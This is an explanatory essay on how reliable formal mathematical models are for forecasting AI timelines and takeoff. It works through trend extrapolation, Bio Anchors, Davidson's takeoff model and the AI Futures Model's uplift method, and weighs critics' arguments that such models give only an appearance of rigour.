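# How reliable are formal mathematical models for forecasting AI progress and takeoff?

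## What a formal forecast of AI progress is

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach certain abilities, and sometimes how fast they will improve afterwards. Some forecasters calculate both using equations and computer simulations. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used several such calculations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Other people think AI progress is too complex and changeable to forecast this way. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal examined the code of an earlier model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, and advised readers to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. The group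 admitted some outright errors, but argued in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that combining these with a model is better than relying on them alone.

### Models, trends and judgement

A formal model is a set of equations, or a simulation, that turns stated assumptions into a forecast. Anyone who works through the calculation with the same assumptions gets the same date, and a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see how the date changes.

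The simplest kind of formal forecast is trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, does this for AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It extended that trend without modelling why the horizon grows, and the line reached tasks of one working month in about mid-2029.

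A structural model represents the causes of progress. For AI, the central cause is that AI helps to build its successors, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a compact model of this feedback loop. Researchers and computing power produce better software. Better software raises the share of research tasks that AI can do, and people then concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks almost instantly, work speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 when *f* is 50% and 100 when *f* is 99%. Forecasters call this factor uplift. With this model's settings, the median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. Unlike a fitted line, a structural model can show what would happen if investment slowed, but it needs inputs that nobody has measured well. Thomas Kwa, who built the METR model in about 15 hours, describes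 its 8 inputs as basically educated guesses. The AI Futures Project's larger AI Futures Model has 33 inputs.

The third way to get a date is unaided judgement, in which a person weighs whatever seems relevant and names a year. Surveys collect many such answers. People can consider evidence that no equation covers, but others cannot inspect their reasoning, and small changes in wording can change the result considerably. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

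### What the forecasts are about

Part of that 69-year gap arises because forecasts predict different events. A forecast may give the day an AI with some ability first exists inside a company, the day it comes into wide use, or the day its effects show up in employment figures. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, complains that the word "timelines" causes the same confusion because it can refer to any of several milestones.

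Modellers have therefore defined milestones by what a company would choose to do. A leading company has an Automated Coder if it would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. To project progress from today's systems to these milestones, many models track effective compute, the computation used to train an AI multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

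Besides the date of a milestone, a formal forecast describes takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff could be fast if there were a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements produce a self-sustaining acceleration without added hardware. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), takeoff sometimes lasts months and sometimes stalls until more computing power arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, trusts it less for takeoff than for milestone dates because so few people have studied takeoff. There are also no measurements yet of AI improving itself without human researchers, so forecasters can't predict takeoff by extending a past trend.

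### A worked example, and how it can fail

Suppose that the best AI has a time horizon of 4 hours, and the question is when the horizon will reach 160 hours, about a month of work. It has to grow 40-fold, which is 5.3 doublings:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(160 ÷ 4)

The answer depends on the assumption about growth.

| Assumption about growth | Months from 4 hours to 160 hours |
|---|---|
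| Every doubling takes 7 months | 37 |
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 21 |
| Doublings start at 7 months, and each takes 10% less time than the last | 30 |
| Growth levels off below 160 hours | never |
| Doublings take 7 months for a year, then 14 months | 63 |
| Doublings take 7 months for a year, then 3.5 months | 25 |

The top two rows differ in the doubling time, which is a parameter, a number in the model that someone must estimate or guess. Doubt about its right value is called parameter uncertainty. Both doubling times have some support. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The later post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and its author expects the pace to slow again. The AI Futures Project's forecasters cut their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months in their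 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This was one reason Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The start and end points are parameters too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data and finds an alternative statistical model that predicts success on the tasks better overall than METR's method, so the 4-hour starting point depends on the choice of method. The end point is even more uncertain. For the model that titotal examined, one forecaster set the horizon of a superhuman coder at a month and a half and another set it at ten years. Starting from 4 hours and doubling every 7 months, reaching the first would take 42 months and reaching the second would take 86.

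A forecaster can also have good numbers but choose the wrong form of curve. Uncertainty about which form is right is called model uncertainty. The third row of the table uses a "superexponential" curve of the kind in the 2025 model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, here 70 months, by which time the curve has passed every possible threshold. As titotal found, the curve with that model's settings would give a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even from a starting horizon of a nanosecond. The modellers include some upward bend because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length, at which point the horizon is infinite. This reasoning supports a bend somewhere, but not the specific figure of 10% per doubling.

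*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and projects a plateau in the near future. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects such fits because the measurements show no slowdown, and because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of the ceiling's height, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. To illustrate how much the choice of curve matters, titotal drew six that all arguably fit the record. The curves' forecasts for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

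Whether an error lies in a model's numbers or in its form depends partly on how the modeller builds it. For example, the AI Futures Model includes a parameter for whether successive doublings get easier or harder, which turns some doubt about form into doubt about a number. METR's note on the simpler model reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

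The last two rows of the table contain a structural break, a change in the process itself that makes past relationships a poor guide. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives one from a simple model of research, in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Automating AI research would push the time horizon's growth rate up instead. In both rows the 7-month figure was exactly right for the whole record, so better measurement of the past would only have made the forecaster more confident in it.

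### Monte Carlo simulation

Forecasters who are unsure of their parameters usually run the model many times with randomly drawn parameters, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and report the spread of outcomes instead of a single date. In the worked example, a forecaster might draw the doubling time uniformly from 4 to 7 months and run the calculation 10,000 times. About 80% of the runs would reach 160 hours between month 23 and month 36. No run would include a plateau or a break in the trend, because the model has neither. The 80% figure equals the real probability of reaching 160 hours in that window only if nothing but the doubling time is uncertain.

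Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 random perturbations of their data and got an 80% interval about two years wide for the arrival of a one-month horizon. They note in the caption that the plot leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, which account for most of their uncertainty. Titotal found that the original *AI 2027* model left out uncertainty in two of its inputs. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, and every run that used the superexponential curve shortened each doubling by exactly 10%, although the 10% figure was among the most influential numbers in the model. Random draws also can't account for mistakes in the code or the equations. When the AI Futures Project addressed the bugs and weaknesses that critics had found, one of its median dates moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

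Modellers often use their own judgement to adjust a model's output. With Eli Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland published a median of mid-2032 instead, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for data shortages that it does not represent.

In August 2026, the most aggressive of the model-based distributions from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. By November, the group had concluded from a METR investigation at the AI company Anthropic that the factor was about 1.7. They treated this as evidence that the model was wrong and began to look for the fault, although unlikely events do sometimes happen and METR's own estimate of Anthropic's pace was imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times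 the historical rate.

### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision is how finely a forecast is stated. One calculation in the November update gave February 2027 as the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. That forecast is stated to the month, so it is more precise than "some time in the next ten years".

Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in 2010. His prediction was precise to the year but wrong. A figure can also be accurate about one thing and misleading about another. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times the recorded figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. The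 test results may still accurately measure performance on the tests.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events and about 70 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has a good calibration record, according to Sarma and colleagues. They warn that skill on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to distant and vague ones.

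### Testing a forecast before the event

A hindcast tests a method without waiting, by using it to forecast a past period from only the data available before that period. For example, a forecaster could fit the time-horizon trend to models released up to 2023, extend it to 2025 and compare the forecast with the measured results. Kwa and colleagues ran a related check in reverse. They took the 2023–2025 trend, left out the very short tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. This is evidence that the trend was steady over those years, but it is weaker than a true hindcast because the researchers already had the data for both periods.

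Structural models of AI research are harder to test in this way. METR thinks a hindcast of its simpler model is probably not feasible, because automation is the main effect in the model and AI automated very little research before 2025. Older data can test the parts about computing power and ordinary software progress, but can barely test the feedback loop on which the forecast depends.

An event that can happen only once also provides little evidence about which forecaster was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and another gives 30%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by two to one, and if it does not, the evidence favours the second by 70 to 40, or 1.75 to one. A careful observer would not change sides over either result. Forecasts of quantities that can be checked every few months, such as the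 speed-up that surprised the AI Futures Project in November, provide more evidence.

Even those checks require reliable measurements, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks don't provide them above 16 hours, a tenth of the horizon in the worked example. Many forecasts are also conditional. The 2027 date from Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if the leading companies slow down on purpose and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that will not count against the forecast.

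## The case for explicit models of AI timelines and takeoff

The people who build formal models of AI progress accept most of these limits, but anyone who names a date has to assume something about what drives progress, and they would rather write the assumptions down. Three models show how the approach developed. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train human-level AI. Tom Davidson's model (2023) added the effect of AI on AI research. The AI Futures Model (2025, revised in 2026) used measurements of AI systems instead of comparisons to the human brain.

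### Bio Anchors

Cotra wrote Bio Anchors for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method assumes that some amount of computation would be enough to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* calls this amount the most subjective of the model's three factors.

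Cotra based the estimates on biology. One is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives as a standard median estimate, 30 years of life come to about 10²⁴ operations. Another is all the computation that evolution needed to produce the brain, which is many orders of magnitude larger. Others start from the size of the human genome, or from the computation needed to train an artificial neural network as large as a brain. That amount depends on how long the network has to run on each piece of training data, which could be seconds or months. Cotra combined the estimates into one probability distribution and left some probability that no amount of computation would be enough.

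The other two factors are trends. Better algorithms lower the requirement at a steady exponential rate. Cheaper hardware and higher spending raise the amount of computation in the largest training run. The forecast date is the point at which the rising line crosses the falling one. If effective compute combines the two trends, the calculation is:

years to the crossing = log₁₀(computation required ÷ largest training run) ÷ factors of ten gained per year

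Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the median training requirement as 10³⁵ operations and the largest training runs of early 2023 as about 10²⁴. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it closes this gap of 11 orders of magnitude after 22 years, in 2045. Cotra used more detailed trends and got a median of around 2050.

In this simplified version, each factor of ten in the requirement adds two years. If the requirement had been the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs during a human upbringing, the gap would have closed by 2023. The choice of biological comparison therefore affects the forecast far more than small errors in chip prices do.

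### Davidson's model of partial automation

In Bio Anchors, algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates until transformative AI arrives. But slightly less capable AI could already do a lot of research. Davidson (2023) modeled this contribution in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

In Davidson's definition, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task.

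The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson admits. With a 5% threshold, one success such as self-driving vehicles could mark the start of takeoff. By 50%, AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since workers earn roughly half of its $100 trillion output. Other writers had measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, but Davidson thought disagreements about the years before human-level AI mattered more.

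Economic growth would be easier to measure than the share of tasks that AI could do, but the *Takeoff speeds report* argues that growth could lag far behind ability. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited mental work would raise output only about fourfold until physical capital or technology improved. Regulation and caution would also delay the use of AI. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but expected companies to take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in 95%.

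The calculation divides a gap by the speed of crossing it. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every cognitive task than one that can do 20% of them. The evidence for its size is thin. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which suggests the gap might be as small as a factor of ten. But machines may have automated over 80% of the mental work that people did in 1700 without coming close to automating the rest, which suggests it could be much larger. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, with a plausible range of 10 to 100 million.

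The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent. Davidson calculated the length of takeoff in several ways.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Four factors of ten, crossed at half a factor a year | 8 |
| Full model, with human investment only | 12 |
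| Full model, with AI also doing research | 5 |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 3 |

The 12-year version includes bottlenecks that the 8-year sum leaves out. The 5-year version adds a feedback loop. As training runs grow, AI can do more tasks, including software and hardware research, which speeds up that research and makes training runs grow faster. Davidson guessed that research would go about 1.3 times as fast when AI could do 20% of research tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast when it could do 40%. He used economic studies of how well machines replace workers to set another parameter, which determines how much the tasks AI can't do slow down everything else.

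The Monte Carlo median is lower still for two reasons. If human-level AI is easy to train, the gap below it can't be very large, so many runs exclude large gaps. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already doing much of the research by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.

Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 for human-level AI using the same distribution of training requirements as Bio Anchors, for which Davidson gives a median of 2053. The feedback contributed to the difference, as did higher spending and the use of spare computing power to run more AIs.

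### The AI Futures Model

By 2025, researchers had several years of measurements of AI doing software work, and the AI Futures Project thought these were a better guide to the computation required than comparisons with the brain. Its model has three stages.

The first stage runs from today to the Automated Coder. The original version started from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusted it in three ways. The trend bends downwards if growth in computing power and staff slows, and upwards as AI helps with research. Successive doublings of the horizon can also get easier for reasons unrelated to AI help.

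The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and its main quantity is "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to write, but a company has only so many chips to run them on, so extra coding ability helps less and less. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment.

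In the third stage, AI does all of the research. Ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, while the AI's taste keeps improving. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without new chips or better coding. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median case, while doublings got shorter in 38% of runs. New computing power can keep progress going in either case.

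Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. They had come to think the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because its target and the curvature of its trend were both so uncertain.

One of the additions extrapolates revenue. The AI Futures Project fitted an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's revenue and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected a slowdown and assumed it would grow five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue also depends on factors other than ability, including how many chips a company sets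 aside for customers and what margin it earns on them.

The other addition, which they trusted most, uses coding uplift, or how much AI helps programmers at AI companies. They found it easier to estimate the uplift an Automated Coder would bring than the time horizon or revenue that would go with one, although time horizons are easier to measure than uplift.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without first working out the results, and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. Three separate teams reaching the same date would have been much stronger evidence, because one person with long-standing views about the date chose all these inputs, and the three methods share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without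 noticing. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing inputs for the uplift method.

### Working the uplift method

The simplified version needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus one and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

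months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.2 = 21

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. All three inputs are disputable, and changing them one at a time moves the date as follows.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
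| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The alternative values come from evidence Lifland and colleagues discuss. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a judgement between these estimates.

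The doubling time has a weaker basis. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. However, the first figure was a median among the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean. The later survey also covered an unusually strong model, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who had a subjective sense that uplift was growing more slowly.

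Each of these changes moves the date by a year or less, while changing the disputed target alone can move a time-horizon forecast by more than three years. This lower sensitivity is an advantage of the uplift method, though its input data are mostly people's impressions of their own productivity.

A reader of the August post questioned the target, asking why a large speed-up should mean that a company could do without its programmers. If AI does 95% of coding tasks almost instantly, the programmers work 20 times faster, but the company still needs them for the other 5%. The full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people, because the modellers find it unrealistic that AI would never manage some important ones. That may well be right, but we still wouldn't know how long the last few tasks will take.

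The full model also lets AI speed up its own development, so uplift doubles faster as the Automated Coder approaches. Kokotajlo's published median, which combined all three methods in the full model, was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030 and Halstead's was January 2029.

### What an explicit model adds

Anyone who says human-level AI is 30 years away is assuming a rate of progress and a distance still to cover, whether or not they write either down. The AI Futures Project describes its model as a way to weigh many considerations openly instead of "all in our head". It also says building models has shown it which arguments matter most.

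That is a good case for stating assumptions, but stated assumptions aren't necessarily more accurate than unstated ones. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* almost entirely from intuition, and thinks this intuition has worked well over the years. The group's best guess is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. Even if that is right, it mainly supports fitting curves to past data, and is weaker evidence for structural models of feedback that has barely begun.

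Explicit models make disagreements easier to locate. Kokotajlo spent months changing the inputs to Bio Anchors and found that the largest source of disagreement with Cotra was the computation required for training. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kokotajlo replaced the 10³⁶ operations in Davidson's model with 3 × 10²⁹, and also used a smaller gap and higher returns to software research. With these inputs, explosive progress in the model began in mid-2028. Two people who compared only their forecast dates could argue for a long time without discovering that they mostly disagreed about one number, though finding that number doesn't settle who is right about it.

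Errors in an explicit model are also easier to find and measure. With median inputs, the AI Futures Project's earlier model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, while its December 2025 model gave December 2031. The group attributed about two years of the difference to smaller speed-ups from AI help before full automation. The old equations had wrongly implied that software improvements never get harder to find, and the code had a bug in how it estimated intermediate speed-ups. Slower growth in computing power and staff, a limit on computing power for experiments, and new parameter values each added about a year.

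Models should be corrected this way, but the correction was uncomfortably large. The group says that changes to its modelling moved its views more than new evidence did. A reader who trusted the first model would have planned for a date five years earlier than the one the group later calculated. By late 2026, new evidence had moved the group's forecasts most of the way back to the original date.

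Scott Alexander worries in Astral Codex Ten that the builder of a model with many uncertain inputs can keep reconsidering any that produce a strange answer, and may stop when the answer matches what most people already think. Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, and its median of 2043 was close to prevailing opinion. Alexander was less suspicious of its three-year takeoff, because few people had a prior view for it to match. Kokotajlo's experience is some evidence against this worry. In December 2025 his intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he lengthened his forecast because the model pointed to a later date.

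The strongest reason to use a structural model is that it can include feedback, where AI speeds up AI research. A trend fitted to past data includes this effect only to the extent that AI was already speeding up research during the period measured. In Davidson's model, adding the feedback cut takeoff from 12 years to 5, and a straight line through past data would miss a change of that kind. The model also produced a result that is hard to reach by intuition. If the difficulty of building human-level AI stays the same, shortening takeoff by two years delays human-level AI by three years, because weaker AI has less time to speed up research.

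People can also use explicit models to compare policies. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training runs, so software improvements take effect only once the company has trained a new AI using them. According to the AI Futures Project, this made the model's predicted takeoff somewhat slower and lets the group estimate the effects of limiting the computing power available for AI development.

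Comparisons between forecasts with and without a policy may be more reliable than the forecast dates themselves. If a model sets the starting point a year too early, the mistake affects both forecasts, and much of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But mistakes about the factor that the policy changes don't cancel. For example, a model that exaggerates how much research depends on computing power will also exaggerate how much a limit on computing power would slow research.

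### Adjusting for unknown errors

The modellers are cautious about their own output. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues released the AI Futures Model, they wrote that only some of its inputs had a basis in data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo did not trust the model very much even for timelines, but trusted no other single method more. Davidson warned that further arguments could easily change the probabilities in the 2023 report.

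They therefore publish forecasts that differ from the model's results.

| Forecast | Model's result | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: length of takeoff, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.3 to 20 years |
| Lifland, December 2025: 90th percentile for the Automated Coder | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland, December 2025: chance of superintelligence within 3 years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |
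| Halstead, August 2026: chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026: chance of the Automated Coder by January 2035 | nearly 90% | 80% |

Some of the changes account for factors the models are known to omit. Lifland raised the chance of a fast takeoff because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Davidson allowed for sudden jumps in ability and delays in deploying AI, neither of which the equations could represent.

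Other changes allow for errors that nobody has found yet. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a date of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland published 2030 instead, and by December 2025 the later date looked better. That experience led Lifland to lengthen the new model's forecast too, but by less, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

One success is little evidence for how large an adjustment should be, or even which way it should go. Unknown errors can also make a model forecast progress that is too slow, as the group's surprise in November 2026 showed. Widening the range is easier to defend than moving the median. Kokotajlo did this in December 2025, keeping the median and giving more probability to both very early and very late dates. Halstead turned some of the judgement into rules. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, Halstead randomly capped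 the length of takeoff in each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. To allow for unforeseen delays, Halstead set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of runs. The numbers are still guesses, but others can inspect and change them.

After METR estimated Anthropic's progress, Lifland and colleagues tried a more systematic adjustment. They left the model unchanged and kept only the runs that matched a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of about 1.2 in May, the forecast dates moved later, because the remaining runs accelerated less sharply. This method uses new evidence to narrow the parameter values, but all the remaining runs use the same equations. If those equations were why the model had given the observed speed-up such a low probability, filtering would not correct them.

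Because of these adjustments, the accuracy of a published date depends on the forecaster's judgement as well as the equations. Judging the model alone requires its unadjusted results, which the AI Futures Project publishes along with the adjusted ones.

### Flawed models as aids to decision

Some people accept titotal's criticisms of the *AI 2027* model but still think it was reasonable to act on the forecast. They point out that doing nothing is also a bet, usually on the unstated assumption that life will continue much as before. Most people have done little to prepare for advanced AI, and many of the preparations that *AI 2027* prompted were modest, such as saving less for retirement or changing jobs. People who made these changes lose something if advanced AI arrives late, but the losses could be far greater if it arrives soon and nobody has prepared. By the time a model as reliable as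 those in physics exists, it could be too late to act.

The reasoning is sound when precautions are cheap, but it doesn't depend on the model being accurate. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if advanced AI arrived within five years. It is worth taking if the probability of early arrival is above 5%. A model's estimate of 50% would justify the precaution, but so would a rough guess of 10%. The model may have helped by making people think about the question, but a much less detailed forecast would have led to the same decision.

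Now suppose the precaution costs 6 units. It is worth taking only if the probability is above 30%, so the model and the rough guess lead to different decisions. The choice now depends on whether 50% is about right, and the fact that inaction is also a bet doesn't help answer that.

Many choices in AI policy can turn out badly if the forecast behind them is wrong. Someone who expects human-level AI in three years might take a government job now, while someone who expects it in 30 might spend a decade gaining expertise first. Doing both well is difficult. Campaigners who warn that it will arrive by an early date also risk their credibility if that date passes without it. Defenders of *AI 2027* are right that there may be no plan that suits every possible date. If there isn't, people have to choose a date to plan around, and a model that is wrong by a decade could lead them to choose badly.

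## The case that formal models work only for simple and stable phenomena

Sceptics doubt that a model of AI progress can be accurate enough to plan around, however openly its builders state their assumptions. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Formal models forecast well where few factors matter and the relations between them hold steady.
2. AI progress depends on many interacting factors, and the relations between them change.
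3. So equations make a forecast of AI progress look rigorous without making it much more accurate.

Critics who defend parts of this argument disagree sharply about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he expected it to arrive sooner than the best-known model forecast. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think such warnings are a poor basis for policy.

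### One measurable factor out of three

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imagined debate with Hans Moravec about Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010. Moravec extended a graph of computing power and expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010. He estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain runs at about the same speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so the hardware forecast was very good, but human-level AI did not follow.

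Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has followed a steady trend. In the debate, Moravec says that even two tenfold errors would shift the date by only about seven years. That may be a fair allowance for mistakes about chips or neurons, but it doesn't cover ignorance of how to build the AI.

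The brain's computation also doesn't determine how much an AI needs. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel, while a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. By Yudkowsky's figures, the brain's computation is also about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. He is therefore confident that a skilled enough builder could make a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses, though a less skilled builder might need far more.

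Yudkowsky jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, to illustrate how little we can learn from one trend. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky thinks some facts about the future are predictable, including that someone will eventually build human-level AI. He thinks dates are much harder to predict until about two years beforehand, and often even then. People foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but two years before each arrived, some still thought it was 50 years away. He chose these examples to make a point, and they leave out any dates that forecasters got right. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* (2022) grades forecasters' records more systematically. Ray Kurzweil, who relied on exponential progress, scored 7%, while the forecasters who did well had detailed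 knowledge of particular subjects.

None of this implies that AI is far off. Bio Anchors gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky thought that was too late, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He offered few dates but once, not entirely seriously, gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

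According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), no such change of method had happened by early 2026. AI had improved mainly through more computation, and researchers could still measure better algorithms by how much computation they saved. Yudkowsky had called algorithmic progress much harder to quantify than computing power, and Cotra's estimate of it was far too low. This was the main reason the Bio Anchors date was too late. The other trends held up well, but an error in one factor was enough to spoil the forecast, as Yudkowsky had warned.

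### Elaborate models that depend on one guess

The blogger nostalgebraist had a different objection to Bio Anchors, and thought the 169-page report mostly restated an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% with the report's own assumption and 34% with no further improvement in hardware. This objection would apply even if AI progress were fairly regular, because a model can have many parts and still depend on one or two numbers that its builder guessed.

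Those settings differ by nearly seven orders of magnitude in computation per dollar, so each factor of ten adds about six percentage points. The model behaves this way because Cotra was so uncertain about how much computation transformative AI would need. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Each extra factor of ten in available computation therefore covers only a small part of the range. The comment calls the report the most useful on the subject but questions whether it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

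Alexander replies that every forecast assumes some background conditions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth. But a slowdown in chip progress is much more likely than a meteor, so a forecaster should give it some probability. A better defence is that a limit on hardware mainly affects forecasts for late in the century, and has much less effect on the chance of transformative AI within 10 or 20 years.

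Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers. This component contributed most to the forecast's error, and Cotra had said it was the one that received the least time. The biological comparisons attracted much more criticism but had little effect. Alexander finds that the forecast barely changes if the model keeps only the most plausible comparison, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days.

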